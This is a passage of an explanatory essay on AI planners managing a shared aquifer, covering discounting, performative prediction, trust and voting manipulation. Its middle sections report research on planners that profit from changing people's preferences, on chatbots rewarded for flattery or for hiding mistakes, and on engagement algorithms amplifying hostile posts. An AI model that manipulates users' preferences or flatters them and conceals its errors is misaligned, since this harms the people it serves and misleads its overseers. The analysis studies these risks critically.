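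Under this rule, impatient people lose influence. After 50 years, the farmer who discounts at 7% has about a twentieth of the weight of the one who discounts at 1%. Millner and Heal defend this with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60 and split it equally. Ada spends her half quickly and Bertha saves hers. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner would give the sisters equal claims to the remaining money, and so would take some from Bertha to give to Ada. Most people would think that unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share.

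The story depends on the same two people being there throughout. In Millner and Heal's other example, a country finds a large oil field and each generation decides how much to extract. A young citizen who favours fast extraction hasn't had her turn yet, and she might reasonably object to being given a small say just because earlier impatient citizens used up theirs. Millner and Heal expect each generation in such cases to judge the future afresh. For the valley, shrinking weights are easier to defend among the present owners than between them and their successors.

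Asking people to plan for others doesn't seem to settle how to weigh the future. Jackson and Yariv had laboratory subjects choose for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by the experimenters' definition. Millner and Heal object that the published experiment tested only stationarity, because subjects never had to revisit a plan after part of it had happened.

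A discount rate that falls because of uncertainty doesn't cause the same trouble. Suppose saltwater may ruin the aquifer, and the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The chance that the water is still good after *t* years is the average *A*(*t*) in the table, so the planner's effective rate falls in the same way. But if the water is still good after 50 years, the lower risk has become about 20 times as likely as the higher one. If the planner takes this into account, its original plan will still look right.

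### The hotel that should wait two years

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, show what such a plan requires of an AI system that acts for several people. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can pay $1 million each to expand it, earning nothing that year, and then get $6 million each in every later year. Alice's yearly discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. If they expand after *k* years, an owner with discount factor *λ* gets a discounted total of

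(3 − 4*λ*ᵏ + 7*λ*ᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − *λ*).

In millions of dollars, that gives:

| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| After one year | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| After two years | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| After three years | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Alice wants to expand now and Bob never wants to, but the sum is highest if they wait two years. A one-year delay gives Bob 5/3 and costs Alice 2/3, so his gain is two and a half times her loss. But if the delay happens *t* years from now, Alice multiplies her loss by (2/3)ᵗ and Bob multiplies his gain by (1/3)ᵗ, so her loss counts 2ᵗ times as much relative to his gain. That multiple is 1 in year 0 and 2 in year 1, both less than two and a half, so the delay is worthwhile. In year 2 it is 4, so they should expand.

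The hotel looks the same in year 2 as in year 0. A planner that considers only the hotel's present condition must make the same choice every year, so it either expands at once, for a total of 13, or never expands, for a total of 13.5. To get 14.1, it has to keep track of how long it has waited.

A planner that recalculates the best plan every year does no better. Each year the best plan is to wait two more years, so it never expands. A planner that foresees its own revisions still waits, because in any year expanding at once is worth 13 and waiting is worth at least 13.5, whatever happens afterwards. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) develops methods for finding stopping rules that groups like this would have no reason to abandon later. For the hotel, the only such rule is never to expand, unless something binds the planner to its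 original plan. A planner that can't keep count of the years could instead expand with a probability of one in four each year, which gives an expected sum of about 13.7.

Bahmani and colleagues proved that the best plan needs to keep track of only the current state and the number of steps so far. After enough steps, it follows the most patient person's preferences and uses the others' only to break ties. Their algorithm finds that long-run policy and then works backwards to the present. It runs quickly unless two people's discount factors are almost identical. Finding the best rule that ignores elapsed time, however, is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

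The two-year wait also depends on how Alice's and Bob's valuations are compared. An income of $1 million a year for ever is worth 3 to Alice and 1.5 to Bob, so a simple sum gives patient people more weight. If the operator decides that a steady income should count equally for both owners, Bob's relative weight doubles and the best wait becomes three years. Bahmani and colleagues allow for weights of any size, but their method provides no way to decide which are fair.

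Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, found the same need for memory in AI agents with several objectives. "Non-Markovian" means that an action's value depends on what happened earlier as well as on the current state. In Pitis's example, an agent values a day of play at 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work at 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Working every day is worth 3.0, but playing today and working every day after that is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.2. So the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day the values are the same, so it plays again, and it ends up playing for ever, which is worth only 1.0. A water planner could similarly keep planning to restrict water use from the following year until the aquifer is dry.

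The remedy is to store one extra number for each objective and multiply it by that objective's discount factor at every step, which produces the same relative weights as Millner and Heal's rule. Pitis points out a serious drawback: the preferences people have at the start then govern every later decision. He suggests letting the old weights fade gradually. In one test, the agent's tastes changed over the first ten steps, so that it came to value an occasional day of play. An agent that never let its weights fade played once and then worked for ever. An agent whose weights faded slowly played once, worked for 50 steps, and then played every tenth step. Judged by the original preferences, the first plan was worth 3.200 and the second 3.198, because those preferences gave so little weight to anything 50 steps away. The people who start a planner can therefore leave the distant future to others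 and lose almost nothing by their own preferences.

### Choosing one person's rate

Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, are uneasy about any scheme in which impatient people lose their influence. They imagine a patient person and one who cares only about today. A planner that respects both preferences gives the impatient person a share on the first day and nothing afterwards. They doubt that the planner could keep to this plan on the second day, when the impatient person still has needs but nothing left.

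One proposal would give the planner a single constant discount rate and weaken the requirement to respect unanimous preferences. Under the weaker condition, called consensus Pareto, the planner must follow a unanimous preference for a plan only if the plan is better for every person when judged at every member's discount rate. A proof shows that, when people's tastes are varied enough, the planner can then combine everyone's utilities within each period, but must use one member's discount rate rather than an average. If the planner must also treat members alike and avoid sudden jumps in its choice of rate when someone's preferences change slightly, it must always use the rate at the same rank, such as the lowest, the median or the highest.

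Suppose five farmers discount the future at 1%, 2%, 4%, 7% and 12%. The median is 4%, and the farmer at 12% can't raise it by claiming 50%, though that would raise the average. If each farmer prefers rates closer to their own, the median is strategyproof, meaning no one gains by misreporting their rate. Such preferences are single-peaked, so by Black's theorem majority voting also selects the median. But the farmers have to vote on the rate itself. Jackson and Yariv showed that when people with different discount factors vote on detailed plans, majority voting generally produces cycles.

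A planner that applies one discount factor to everyone can overlook an exchange that both parties want. Suppose Ann's discount factor is 0.9, Ben's is 0.5, and the median is a third farmer's 0.7. Ben would like one unit of utility from Ann now in return for 1.3 next year. Ann gains 0.9 × 1.3 − 1 = 0.17, and Ben gains 1 − 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.35. But because the planner uses 0.7 for both, their gains and losses cancel in each year, and it gives the exchange no value. It would reject the exchange if making it used up any utility at all. The hotel has only two owners, so the planner must adopt either Alice's rate or Bob's, and the sum is 13 or 13.5 instead of 14.1.

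Hayashi and Lombardi defend the weaker condition by arguing that people aren't fully responsible for how patient they are. Patience depends partly on upbringing, education and poverty, so a planner shouldn't treat every difference in discount rates as a matter of taste. This is fair for someone who discounts heavily because the rent is due on Friday. But upbringing and poverty shape most preferences, including where to live and what work to do, and few people would let a planner override all of those. The median rate makes most sense for a shared resource such as the aquifer, where the valley needs one policy. Farmers can still arrange private exchanges if the operator allows it.

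*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) offers another solution for a reward whose arrival date is uncertain. For each person, the planner finds the guaranteed date that the person would consider just as good as the uncertain one, then averages these dates. This combines different attitudes to delay without breaking stationarity, but it covers a narrower kind of choice than planning a whole stream of benefits.

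### Futures without an end

A discount factor below 1 also keeps totals finite. Without one, 10 units of utility a year forever and 5 units a year forever both add up to infinity, so the planner can't rank restraint and pumping by their totals.

In 2003, the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no formula for scoring endless futures, with one utility for each generation, can have both of the following properties. The first is that the score rises whenever one generation gains and none loses. The second is that the score stays the same when two generations swap utilities, because the planner shouldn't care who comes first. A discounted sum has the first property but not the second.

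The proof uses futures in which every year is either good or bad. All the fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed in some order. Each number *x* between 0 and 1 then defines a future in which year *n* is good if the *n*th fraction is below *x*, and bad otherwise. Turning one of its bad years into a good one must raise the score, which leaves a gap between the old score and the new one. A larger *x* adds infinitely many good years, and by swapping two years where necessary, one can show that its score lies above the whole gap. Each *x* therefore has its own gap on the number line, and none of the gaps overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so each *x* would need a different fraction. But there are too many values of *x* to list, while all the fractions fit in a list, so the score can't exist.

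The theorem rules out a score for every possible future, but a planner can still compare many of them. In the valley, the running total for restraint overtakes the total for pumping after year 16 and stays ahead, so a planner can prefer restraint without discounting the future. It fails to rank two futures only when their running totals keep overtaking each other.

The expected total is also finite if society has a small chance of ending each year, and every generation that comes into existence still counts equally. Stern's figure of 0.1% a year implies that society would last about 1,000 years on average. Hayashi and Lombardi note that Arrow accepted discounting because refusing to discount contradicted other standard assumptions. They cite 2018 work by Graciela Chichilnisky, Peter Hammond and Stern showing that discounting for extinction, together with two other assumptions, removes this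 contradiction.

Choosing a constant discount rate also sets a rough horizon. At 1%, everything after year 460 has a hundredth of the total weight, and at 7% the same is true of everything after year 66. If utilities have an upper limit, no improvement in those later years can outweigh a large enough loss in the earlier ones.

### Where forecasts fail

Some operators would rather not count effects that are too far ahead to predict, and they have good reasons. If they counted those effects, guesses about the year 2300 could outweigh solid knowledge about next year, and an operator could defend almost any policy by claiming that it will do good eventually.

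But a planner shouldn't give later effects no weight just because it can't predict them well. If it stops counting after 15 years because it can't forecast crop prices beyond then, it will drain the aquifer, since pumping earns each farm 155 over that period and restraint earns it 150. Yet it can be almost certain that an empty aquifer will be worth less to the valley than a full one.

If the planner has no information about how its options differ after year 15, later effects give it no reason to change its choice, so it doesn't need a cut-off. If it does have some information, a cut-off discards it. How well people can predict something also depends more on the subject than on the date. Physicists can say how radioactive a barrel of waste will be in ten thousand years, even though nobody can say what wheat will cost in ten years.

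Engineers who build controllers with short horizons often add an estimated value for the system's final state. In the valley, the planner could forecast 15 years in detail and then add the value of the water still in the ground to restraint's score. Restraint then scores higher if that water is worth more than 5 to each farm. Since the water is worth an extra 5 a year, this holds if farming is expected to continue for more than one year beyond the forecast.

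For other effects, the planner can weight each forecast by how likely it is to be right. This discounts a doubtful forecast for next year more heavily than a reliable one for the next century. But a story with a one-in-a-million chance of being true could still outweigh all the planner's information about the wells if it involves billions of lives. An operator might exclude probabilities that have no evidence behind them, but would then need a rule for what counts as evidence.

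### The time preferences of language models

An operator who uses a language model to compare plans may also introduce a discount rate that nobody chose. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models with questions that economists use on people. The models chose between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and gave the point at which they would switch to the later payment. The researchers converted the answers into discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95.

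They then told the models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would have moved by 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close, and both reason step by step before they answer. Some others, including GPT-4o, discounted the future more heavily when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while the smaller of two Llama models gave widely varying answers to the same question.

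DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also favoured later rewards when they played a finance minister, and earlier ones when they played someone living through a disaster. When told to act as an AI, they were future-oriented. None of the twelve models changed its answers in a consistent way when told that the person lived in Iran, the United States or Europe. Because the study didn't establish how patience really differs between those places, this could mean either that the models ignored differences between people or that they avoided stereotypes.

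The inconsistency is a good reason not to leave discounting to a model's judgement, even though newer models have replaced the ones in this study and choices about small sums over weeks reveal little about how a model would value an aquifer over decades. An operator can ask the model only to predict each plan's effects in each year, then apply a published discount rate to those effects. Anyone in the valley could then repeat the calculation at 1%, 4% or 7% and see whether the recommended plan changes.

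## Predicting systemic effects when the planner also changes what people want

A published discount rate is useful only if the planner can predict each plan's effects in each year. Past records are a poor guide to those effects because they show how people behaved before the plan existed, and people change their behavior in response to plans.

Suppose five of the valley's ten farms pump one unit of water a year and the other five pump two, and the store falls by 5 units a year. The planner announces that in five years it will limit total pumping to 10 units and divide them in proportion to what each farm has pumped until then. From the records, it predicts that the store will fall by 25 units before the limit starts. But a farm that keeps pumping one unit will permanently get half as much water as a farm that pumps two, so the five farms that pumped one unit switch to two, and the store falls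 by 50. The records were accurate, but they came from a time when a farm couldn't get a bigger share by pumping more.

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. He criticized large economic models that predicted the effects of government policy from past correlations. The usual remedy is to model what people want and what they can do, and work out how they would respond to a new rule. A planner that did this would have foreseen the rush to pump. But the remedy assumes that people's wants stay the same when the policy changes, and a planner can also change what they want.

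### Forecasts that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast that nobody acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in holding that every prediction about people is performative. But a planner makes forecasts in order to act on them.

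The usual response is to refit the model to the new data and repeat. For example, a town might use a forecast of water demand to decide how much land to open for new houses. Existing houses use 40 units, and new houses add half the forecast amount. If the planner forecasts 40, demand turns out to be 60. It refits and forecasts 60, and demand rises to 70. The next refit brings demand to 75, and the forecast and demand eventually settle at 80, where they match and refitting no longer changes the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

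The forecast of 80 units would be just as accurate if that much demand were a disaster. Suppose the town's springs can supply only 60. A planner that kept forecasting 40 would keep demand at 60, which the springs can sustain, but its forecast would be 20 too low every year. An operator who rewards accuracy would have the forecast raised to correct that error, and demand would rise with it until the springs failed. It is better for the town to choose how much land to open and for the planner to predict the demand that would follow from each choice.

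Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out the general case. If demand is *a* plus *b* times the forecast, the stable point is *a*/(1 − *b*), and each round of refitting multiplies the remaining error by *b*. The process therefore settles only if *b* lies between −1 and 1. With *a* at 40:

| Effect of each forecast unit on demand | Successive forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adds half a unit | 40, 60, 70, 75 | Settles at 80 |
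| Removes half a unit | 40, 20, 30, 25 | Settles at about 26.7 |
| Adds one unit | 40, 80, 120, 160 | Grows without limit |
| Removes one unit | 40, 0, 40, 0 | Alternates for ever |

Traffic forecasts can work like the last row, because drivers who hear that a road is clear will fill it.

If the effect is constant, a planner can measure it from three forecasts. In the town, the forecast rose by 20 and then by 10, so *b* is one half. The part of demand that doesn't depend on the forecast is 60 − ½ × 40, or 40, so the planner can calculate the stable point of 80 without waiting to reach it. But Hardt shows that this method fails if the effect changes over time, as it may well do over decades.

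Hardt also proves that a penalty on large forecasts can make refitting settle even if the feedback is strong. If each forecast unit adds 1.5 units of demand and the penalty halves every refitted forecast, the forecasts settle at 80, half the actual demand of 160. The forecasts for different items are still in the right proportions if the feedback is equally strong for all of them, which is enough for ranking videos but not for sizing a reservoir.

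A planner scored on accuracy may also score better by making people more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 50% plus a fifth of the forecast. A forecast of 62.5% is then exactly right, and its average squared error is 0.2344. A forecast of 66.7% is slightly wrong, because it makes the chance of heads 63.3%, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.2333. The error is lower because the second forecast makes the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict.

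Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting reaches a stable point if small changes in the model have small enough effects on people and the measure of error is well behaved. The most accurate forecast is then close to the stable one. A later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), describes extensions to several models that refit at the same time, to effects that spread through networks, and to people who lose trust after bad predictions. These results also require limits on how strongly predictions affect people, and a planner that controls a valley's water may well exceed those limits.

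### The record of long-range forecasts

There is little direct evidence on how well anyone predicts social changes decades ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper test of ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years. Old forecasts provide evidence sooner, but many are too vague to score. Others are precise but can't be checked, for example because an agency no longer publishes the necessary figures.

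*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few real tests of long-range forecasting. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and well-informed generalists estimated how likely various events were over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 their answers could be scored. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. Accuracy fell faster, the further ahead the forecast, on subjects where expertise hadn't helped even in the short run.

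This is encouraging for predictions about the aquifer, where hydrologists have real expertise and the amount of stored water changes slowly, but less so for predictions of what farmers will grow or want. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of success, and they admit that their samples were small and that the forecasters had to hurry. In the earlier and larger project that supplied the data, experts had trouble predicting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators more accurately than simple extrapolation did.

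The result also depends on which of many possible histories happened. The experts' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a nuclear bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they assumed that there had been a nuclear war. A planner that made one large decision for one valley would have even fewer outcomes to be judged by.

Computers can avoid some human errors in combining risks over time. If an accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. People who average the yearly risks get 1%, and people who add them get 100%. But a computer's answer will also be wrong if the yearly figure is wrong.

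Tests of language models mostly cover shorter periods. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested the leading models of mid-2025 on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models appeared to beat the site's crowd of users but did clearly worse than a group of expert forecasters. Models have improved a lot since then, so the comparison with experts may be out of date. The questions also came from two quarters of a tournament, so the results are weak evidence of how well models can forecast 2050.

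*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) comes closer to a planner's task. It tested whether models can predict the results of longitudinal studies, which follow people over time. Models with more general knowledge performed better, but skill at multi-step reasoning was almost unrelated to performance. The best model tested, an older open one called Yi 1.5 34B, was right 65% of the time. The trend suggested that accuracy would reach at most 77% if developers only added computing power to the first stage of training. Other improvements could raise that limit by an unknown amount. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that societies are predictable only up to a point, but notes that this point is unknown.

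An excellent forecaster of events might still be a poor planner, because a planner has to predict what would happen under each option but can observe only the result of the one it chose. If it rejects tradable quotas because it predicts that a few rich farms would buy all the water, nothing that happens under the cap can prove that prediction wrong. It could try quotas on two farms first, but that wouldn't show what happens when all ten trade. Systemic effects only appear when the whole system changes, so a good test needs several similar valleys, some with quotas and some without.

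### A planner that profits from changing minds

Suppose Ann values keeping her orchard at 10 a year and a yearly payment for leaving the land dry at 6. The planner could send her stories about failed orchards and about neighbours who retired happily on the payment. After a year of this, she would value the two options differently:

| | Before the stories | After the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the orchard | 10 | 2 |
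| Take the payment | 6 | 12 |

Her satisfaction is 10 a year if the planner leaves her alone and she keeps the orchard, and 12 if it changes her mind and then pays her. A planner scored on later satisfaction therefore scores higher if it changes her preferences. It doesn't need to intend any manipulation, because it may have learned by trial and error that people who receive such stories later give higher ratings.

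Looking further ahead makes this worse. Suppose that in the first year the planner gives her something she still values at only 6. Over *n* years, her satisfaction adds up to 12*n* − 6 with the stories and 10*n* without them, so after three years her total is higher with the stories. With discounting, it is higher whenever the discount factor is above 2/3. A planner that gives any serious weight to the next decade has a discount factor well above that.

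In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove that, under fairly weak conditions, a system that maximizes the sum of a person's satisfaction at each moment will change their preferences if the new ones are easier to satisfy and its horizon is long enough. But a short horizon doesn't solve the problem. Their example is clickbait, which pleases people at first and then makes them distrust all recommendations. A system that considers only the next click will show it, while one with a longer horizon will account for the later distrust and stop. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

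A planner that serves many people has a further reason to influence their preferences. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) observes that a group with less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy. Suppose five farmers value keeping a marsh at 10 and draining it at 0, while five others value draining it at 10 and keeping it at 0. Keeping or draining the marsh then gives a total of 50. If the planner converts either group to the other's view and acts on it, the total is 100. Because the total is the same whichever group is converted, an operator with an interest in the marsh could determine the outcome with a slight nudge. A fair vote held afterwards would unanimously support the operator's choice and give it an authority it didn't deserve.

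The claim that Ann is better off also assumes that a unit of her later satisfaction equals a unit of her earlier satisfaction. This is the same kind of judgement as comparing Ann's satisfaction with Ben's. If the operator can't defend that assumption, the difference between 12 and 10 doesn't show that she is better off.

### Which version of a person to satisfy

An operator could respond by specifying when the preferences that count have to be Ann's. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of doing so. Applied to Ann, who would keep her orchard if left alone, they work out as follows:

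| Preferences the planner serves | What it does about Ann | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | Leaves the orchard | Locks in views she might outgrow |
| Those she has at the end | Changes her mind | Permits almost any influence |
| Those she has at each moment | Changes her mind if the horizon is over three years | Rewards making people easy to please |
| Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Leaves the orchard | Misses delayed effects |
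| Those she would have developed without the planner | Leaves the orchard | Gives up on helping her to improve on them |
| Those at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Leaves the orchard | May forbid nearly everything |
| Her idealised preferences | Depends on what the operator counts as ideal | Somebody has to choose the ideal |
| Every set she might come to have, each of which must prefer the plan to no planner | Leaves the orchard | Often allows only inaction |

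Several of these resemble methods that developers already use. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time serve people's preferences at each moment. Standard chatbot training, in which people judge a response after reading it, is closer to serving their final preferences. This training can reward the chatbot for flattering them or hiding its mistakes, as long as they approve at the end.

A planner that serves initial preferences gains nothing by making Ann want something else, so this approach seems safest. But if someone talked her out of wanting the orchard before the planner started, the planner will keep her that way, and will even try to talk her out of it again if she begins to miss the trees. Asking her every year may not help, since by then she sincerely wants what the planner has been giving her. As with the town that settled at 80, the planner's picture of her is accurate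 because the planner helped to make her fit it.

The planner may also change people while serving their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life, which he turns out to hate, and then keeps him there because his earlier self would have approved. The same can happen with idealised preferences if the ideal Derek would also choose poetry.

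The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows the planner to influence a person when every version of that person that might result agrees that the influence is better than having no planner. A lesson about groundwater would pass if Ann would be glad of it both before and after. But the more her possible selves disagree, the fewer plans pass. In the two main examples where possible selves disagree sharply, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing, which for a shared aquifer means letting the pumping continue.

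Carroll and colleagues conclude that every rule either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their evidence is a set of small invented cases, which show that each rule can fail but not how often. Most of the rules in the table leave Ann's orchard alone, and an operator could reasonably prefer a rule that rarely fails to one that always rewards manipulation. But the cases also make the planner's task easier than it would be in practice, because they assume that the planner has exact information about what people want and how its actions would change it.

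A deeper difficulty is that the operator can't tell from the numbers whether an influence is legitimate. Ann's table could also describe a pupil who prefers games to books until a good teacher changes her mind. Carroll and colleagues show that changing the story in one of their examples, but not the mathematics, can make the same influence look welcome. The operator has to judge how the change came about as well as how satisfied people are afterwards.

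### Evidence from social media feeds

Recommender systems give some idea of what happens in practice, since they learn from people's behaviour and then affect what millions of people see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. The algorithm predicted engagement, such as replies, reposts and time spent on a post. Participants then rated all the posts without knowing which list they came from.

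The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the latest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. People wanted the algorithm's posts very slightly more overall (0.06), but wanted its political posts less (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so an operator that measured only time spent would have concluded that people preferred the algorithm's political posts.

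Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the posts each person said they wanted. Its posts were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want therefore corrects one error of engagement ranking and may strengthen another, although a pool of about 20 posts per person left few civil posts from the other side to choose from.

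This study shows a gap at one moment between what people click on and what they say they want. It doesn't show that the feed changed anybody. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether a feed changes people, with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer before the 2024 American election. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to opponents or to democratic norms. After three days without changes, for a week it moved such posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's.

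Compared with a group whose feeds were unaltered, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the trend in American polarisation. Anger changed by about five points while people were scrolling, but the difference had gone by the final survey. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of the site, and how much they used it or reposted did not change significantly.

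These are small effects over one week, and warmth towards a party isn't the same as a preference between policies. Even so, an operator could shift how people feel about each other by reordering posts, and neither the people nor the usual engagement figures would reveal it. Ranking can also favour one political side without anyone planning it. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites an experiment on about two million users in which Twitter's algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones.

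Longer experiments have found smaller effects. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds, measured their hostility to the other party between two weeks and three months later, and found no significant effect. But such experiments compare people on the same platform. If an algorithm rewards angry posts and writers respond by producing more of them, people see the angrier posts whether or not their feeds were altered. The comparison then misses the effect, for the same reason that a trial of water quotas on two farms fails.

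Some systems now aim at longer-term results. Milli and colleagues describe a recommender that learns from when people return to a platform, on the theory that a return reflects considered judgement better than a click does. Carroll and colleagues list systems that optimise for purchases, progress in education and emotional well-being. A long-term target can remove the reward for clickbait, but people also return to things they have become dependent on. A measure the system can't easily influence, such as an exam set by someone else, is safer than a rating from the person the system is optimised to satisfy.

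### Telling satisfied preferences from manufactured ones

An operator who claims that a planner satisfies people should be able to show that they are better off by the preferences they had before it began. Ann originally valued her orchard at 10 and the payment at 6, so by those preferences exchanging one for the other is a loss of 4. Her satisfaction still rises by 2, from 10 to 12, because she now values the payment at 12. An operator can calculate this loss only if somebody recorded her preferences before the planner began.

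Failing this test doesn't prove manipulation, because people can come to enjoy things they once didn't want to try, like the pineapple in Sobel's example. To distinguish learning from manipulation, the operator can tell people in advance what the planner will show them and why, and ask whether they accept it. Information about the aquifer should still persuade Ann when she knows why she is getting it and has heard the other side. If the stories about failed orchards change her preference only while she doesn't know why she is getting them, the planner is manipulating her.

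The direction of the changes is also informative. Accurate information should make some people harder to satisfy, for example when a farmer learns that her well is contaminated and wants it cleaned. If nearly everyone ends up wanting what is cheapest to provide, or people in a divided valley come to agree on whatever suits the operator, the planner has probably been rewarded for changing people. The operator can check for this before deploying the planner by running it on simulated farmers who have the same preferences but differ in how easily they are swayed. If the planner gives the more easily swayed farmers different plans, it is exploiting that difference.

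Simulated farmers may not respond as real ones do, so the operator also needs a comparison with people the planner has left alone. If farmers in a similar valley lose interest in orchards at the same rate, the planner probably didn't cause the change in Ann's interest. The comparison has to be between whole valleys, because neighbours talk to each other, and last as long as the effects take to appear. For an aquifer that takes ten years to empty, the planner would have to make most of its decisions before the operator had the results.

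## Grounds for trusting a planner

The farmers would therefore have to hand over their pumps before they could see how the planner's decisions turned out, so they would need a reason to trust it other than its results.

*Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, distinguishes trust from reliance. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because he had never agreed to tell them the time. For Baier, trust means putting something we care about in another person's power and counting on their goodwill. On this view, the farmers can rely on a planner as they rely on a bridge, but only the people who build and run the planner can betray them.

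The political scientist Russell Hardin put less weight on goodwill, arguing that we trust people when we think they have their own reasons to take our interests seriously, usually because they want to keep dealing with us. An operator has such a reason if its contract comes up for renewal every three years, but not if nobody can dismiss it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill objects to treating more trust as a goal in itself, because trusting people who don't deserve it does harm. She wants people to trust those who are trustworthy, by which she means honest, competent and reliable, and to have evidence that lets them tell who is.

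A farmer also needs to know when to do as the planner directs. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a person should accept someone's direction if following it is likely to help them act better on their own reasons than relying on their own judgement would. The answer can differ from person to person, and in one of Raz's examples, an expert pharmacologist may have no reason to defer to the government about drug safety, although most people have one. Raz excluded matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well.

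A farmer who looks 30 years ahead prefers the 300 from restraint to the 230 from pumping, but she can't get the 300 by holding back alone. A planner that binds all ten farms therefore passes Raz's test for her, but one that only advises her fails it, even if it is right about the aquifer, because she would lose by following the advice while her neighbours ignored it. Passing the test doesn't make the planner legitimate, but legitimacy alone gives people little reason to welcome a planner that makes them worse at pursuing what they care about.

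### Mutual gain

The simplest reason to accept a plan is that you gain from it. Over 30 years, restraint brings each farm 70 more than pumping does. But a farmer who will leave in five years gets 50 from restraint and would get 65 from pumping, so she loses 15. Unless she cares about whoever farms there next, the plan fails Raz's test for her. If the other nine farmers all stay for 30 years, they gain 630 between them and can easily afford to pay her the 15, which costs each of them less than 2.

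If they pay her 3 each year, she hardly has to trust anyone. The farmers who stay have to trust the planner much more, because they give up 3 a year for ten years and don't come out ahead until after year 16. If the plan collapses in year ten, they can still pump the water they saved, so they lose only time. They lose much more if someone else takes the water, for example if the operator sells it to a city.

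Compensation also gives people a reason to lie. If the planner pays everyone who claims to be leaving within five years, farmers who mean to stay will claim it too, and if all ten do, nobody is left to fund the payments. A farmer who relies on the planner therefore also relies on her neighbours' reports.

### Honest reports

Suppose the three farmers who disagreed about the cap, quotas and free pumping use a planner that first compares the cap with quotas, then compares the winner with free pumping. If they all report honestly, the cap beats quotas but loses to free pumping, which is farmer 1's last choice. If farmer 1 pretends to prefer quotas to the cap, quotas win both comparisons, and farmer 1 gets their second choice instead of their last.

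A different voting rule would not solve the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system without an element of chance is open to this kind of misreporting, and Mark Satterthwaite reached the same result independently. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives a precise statement of what is now the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a rule picks one option from people's rankings without using chance, at least one of the following is true:

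- someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking;
- one person always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes;
- no more than two options can ever win.

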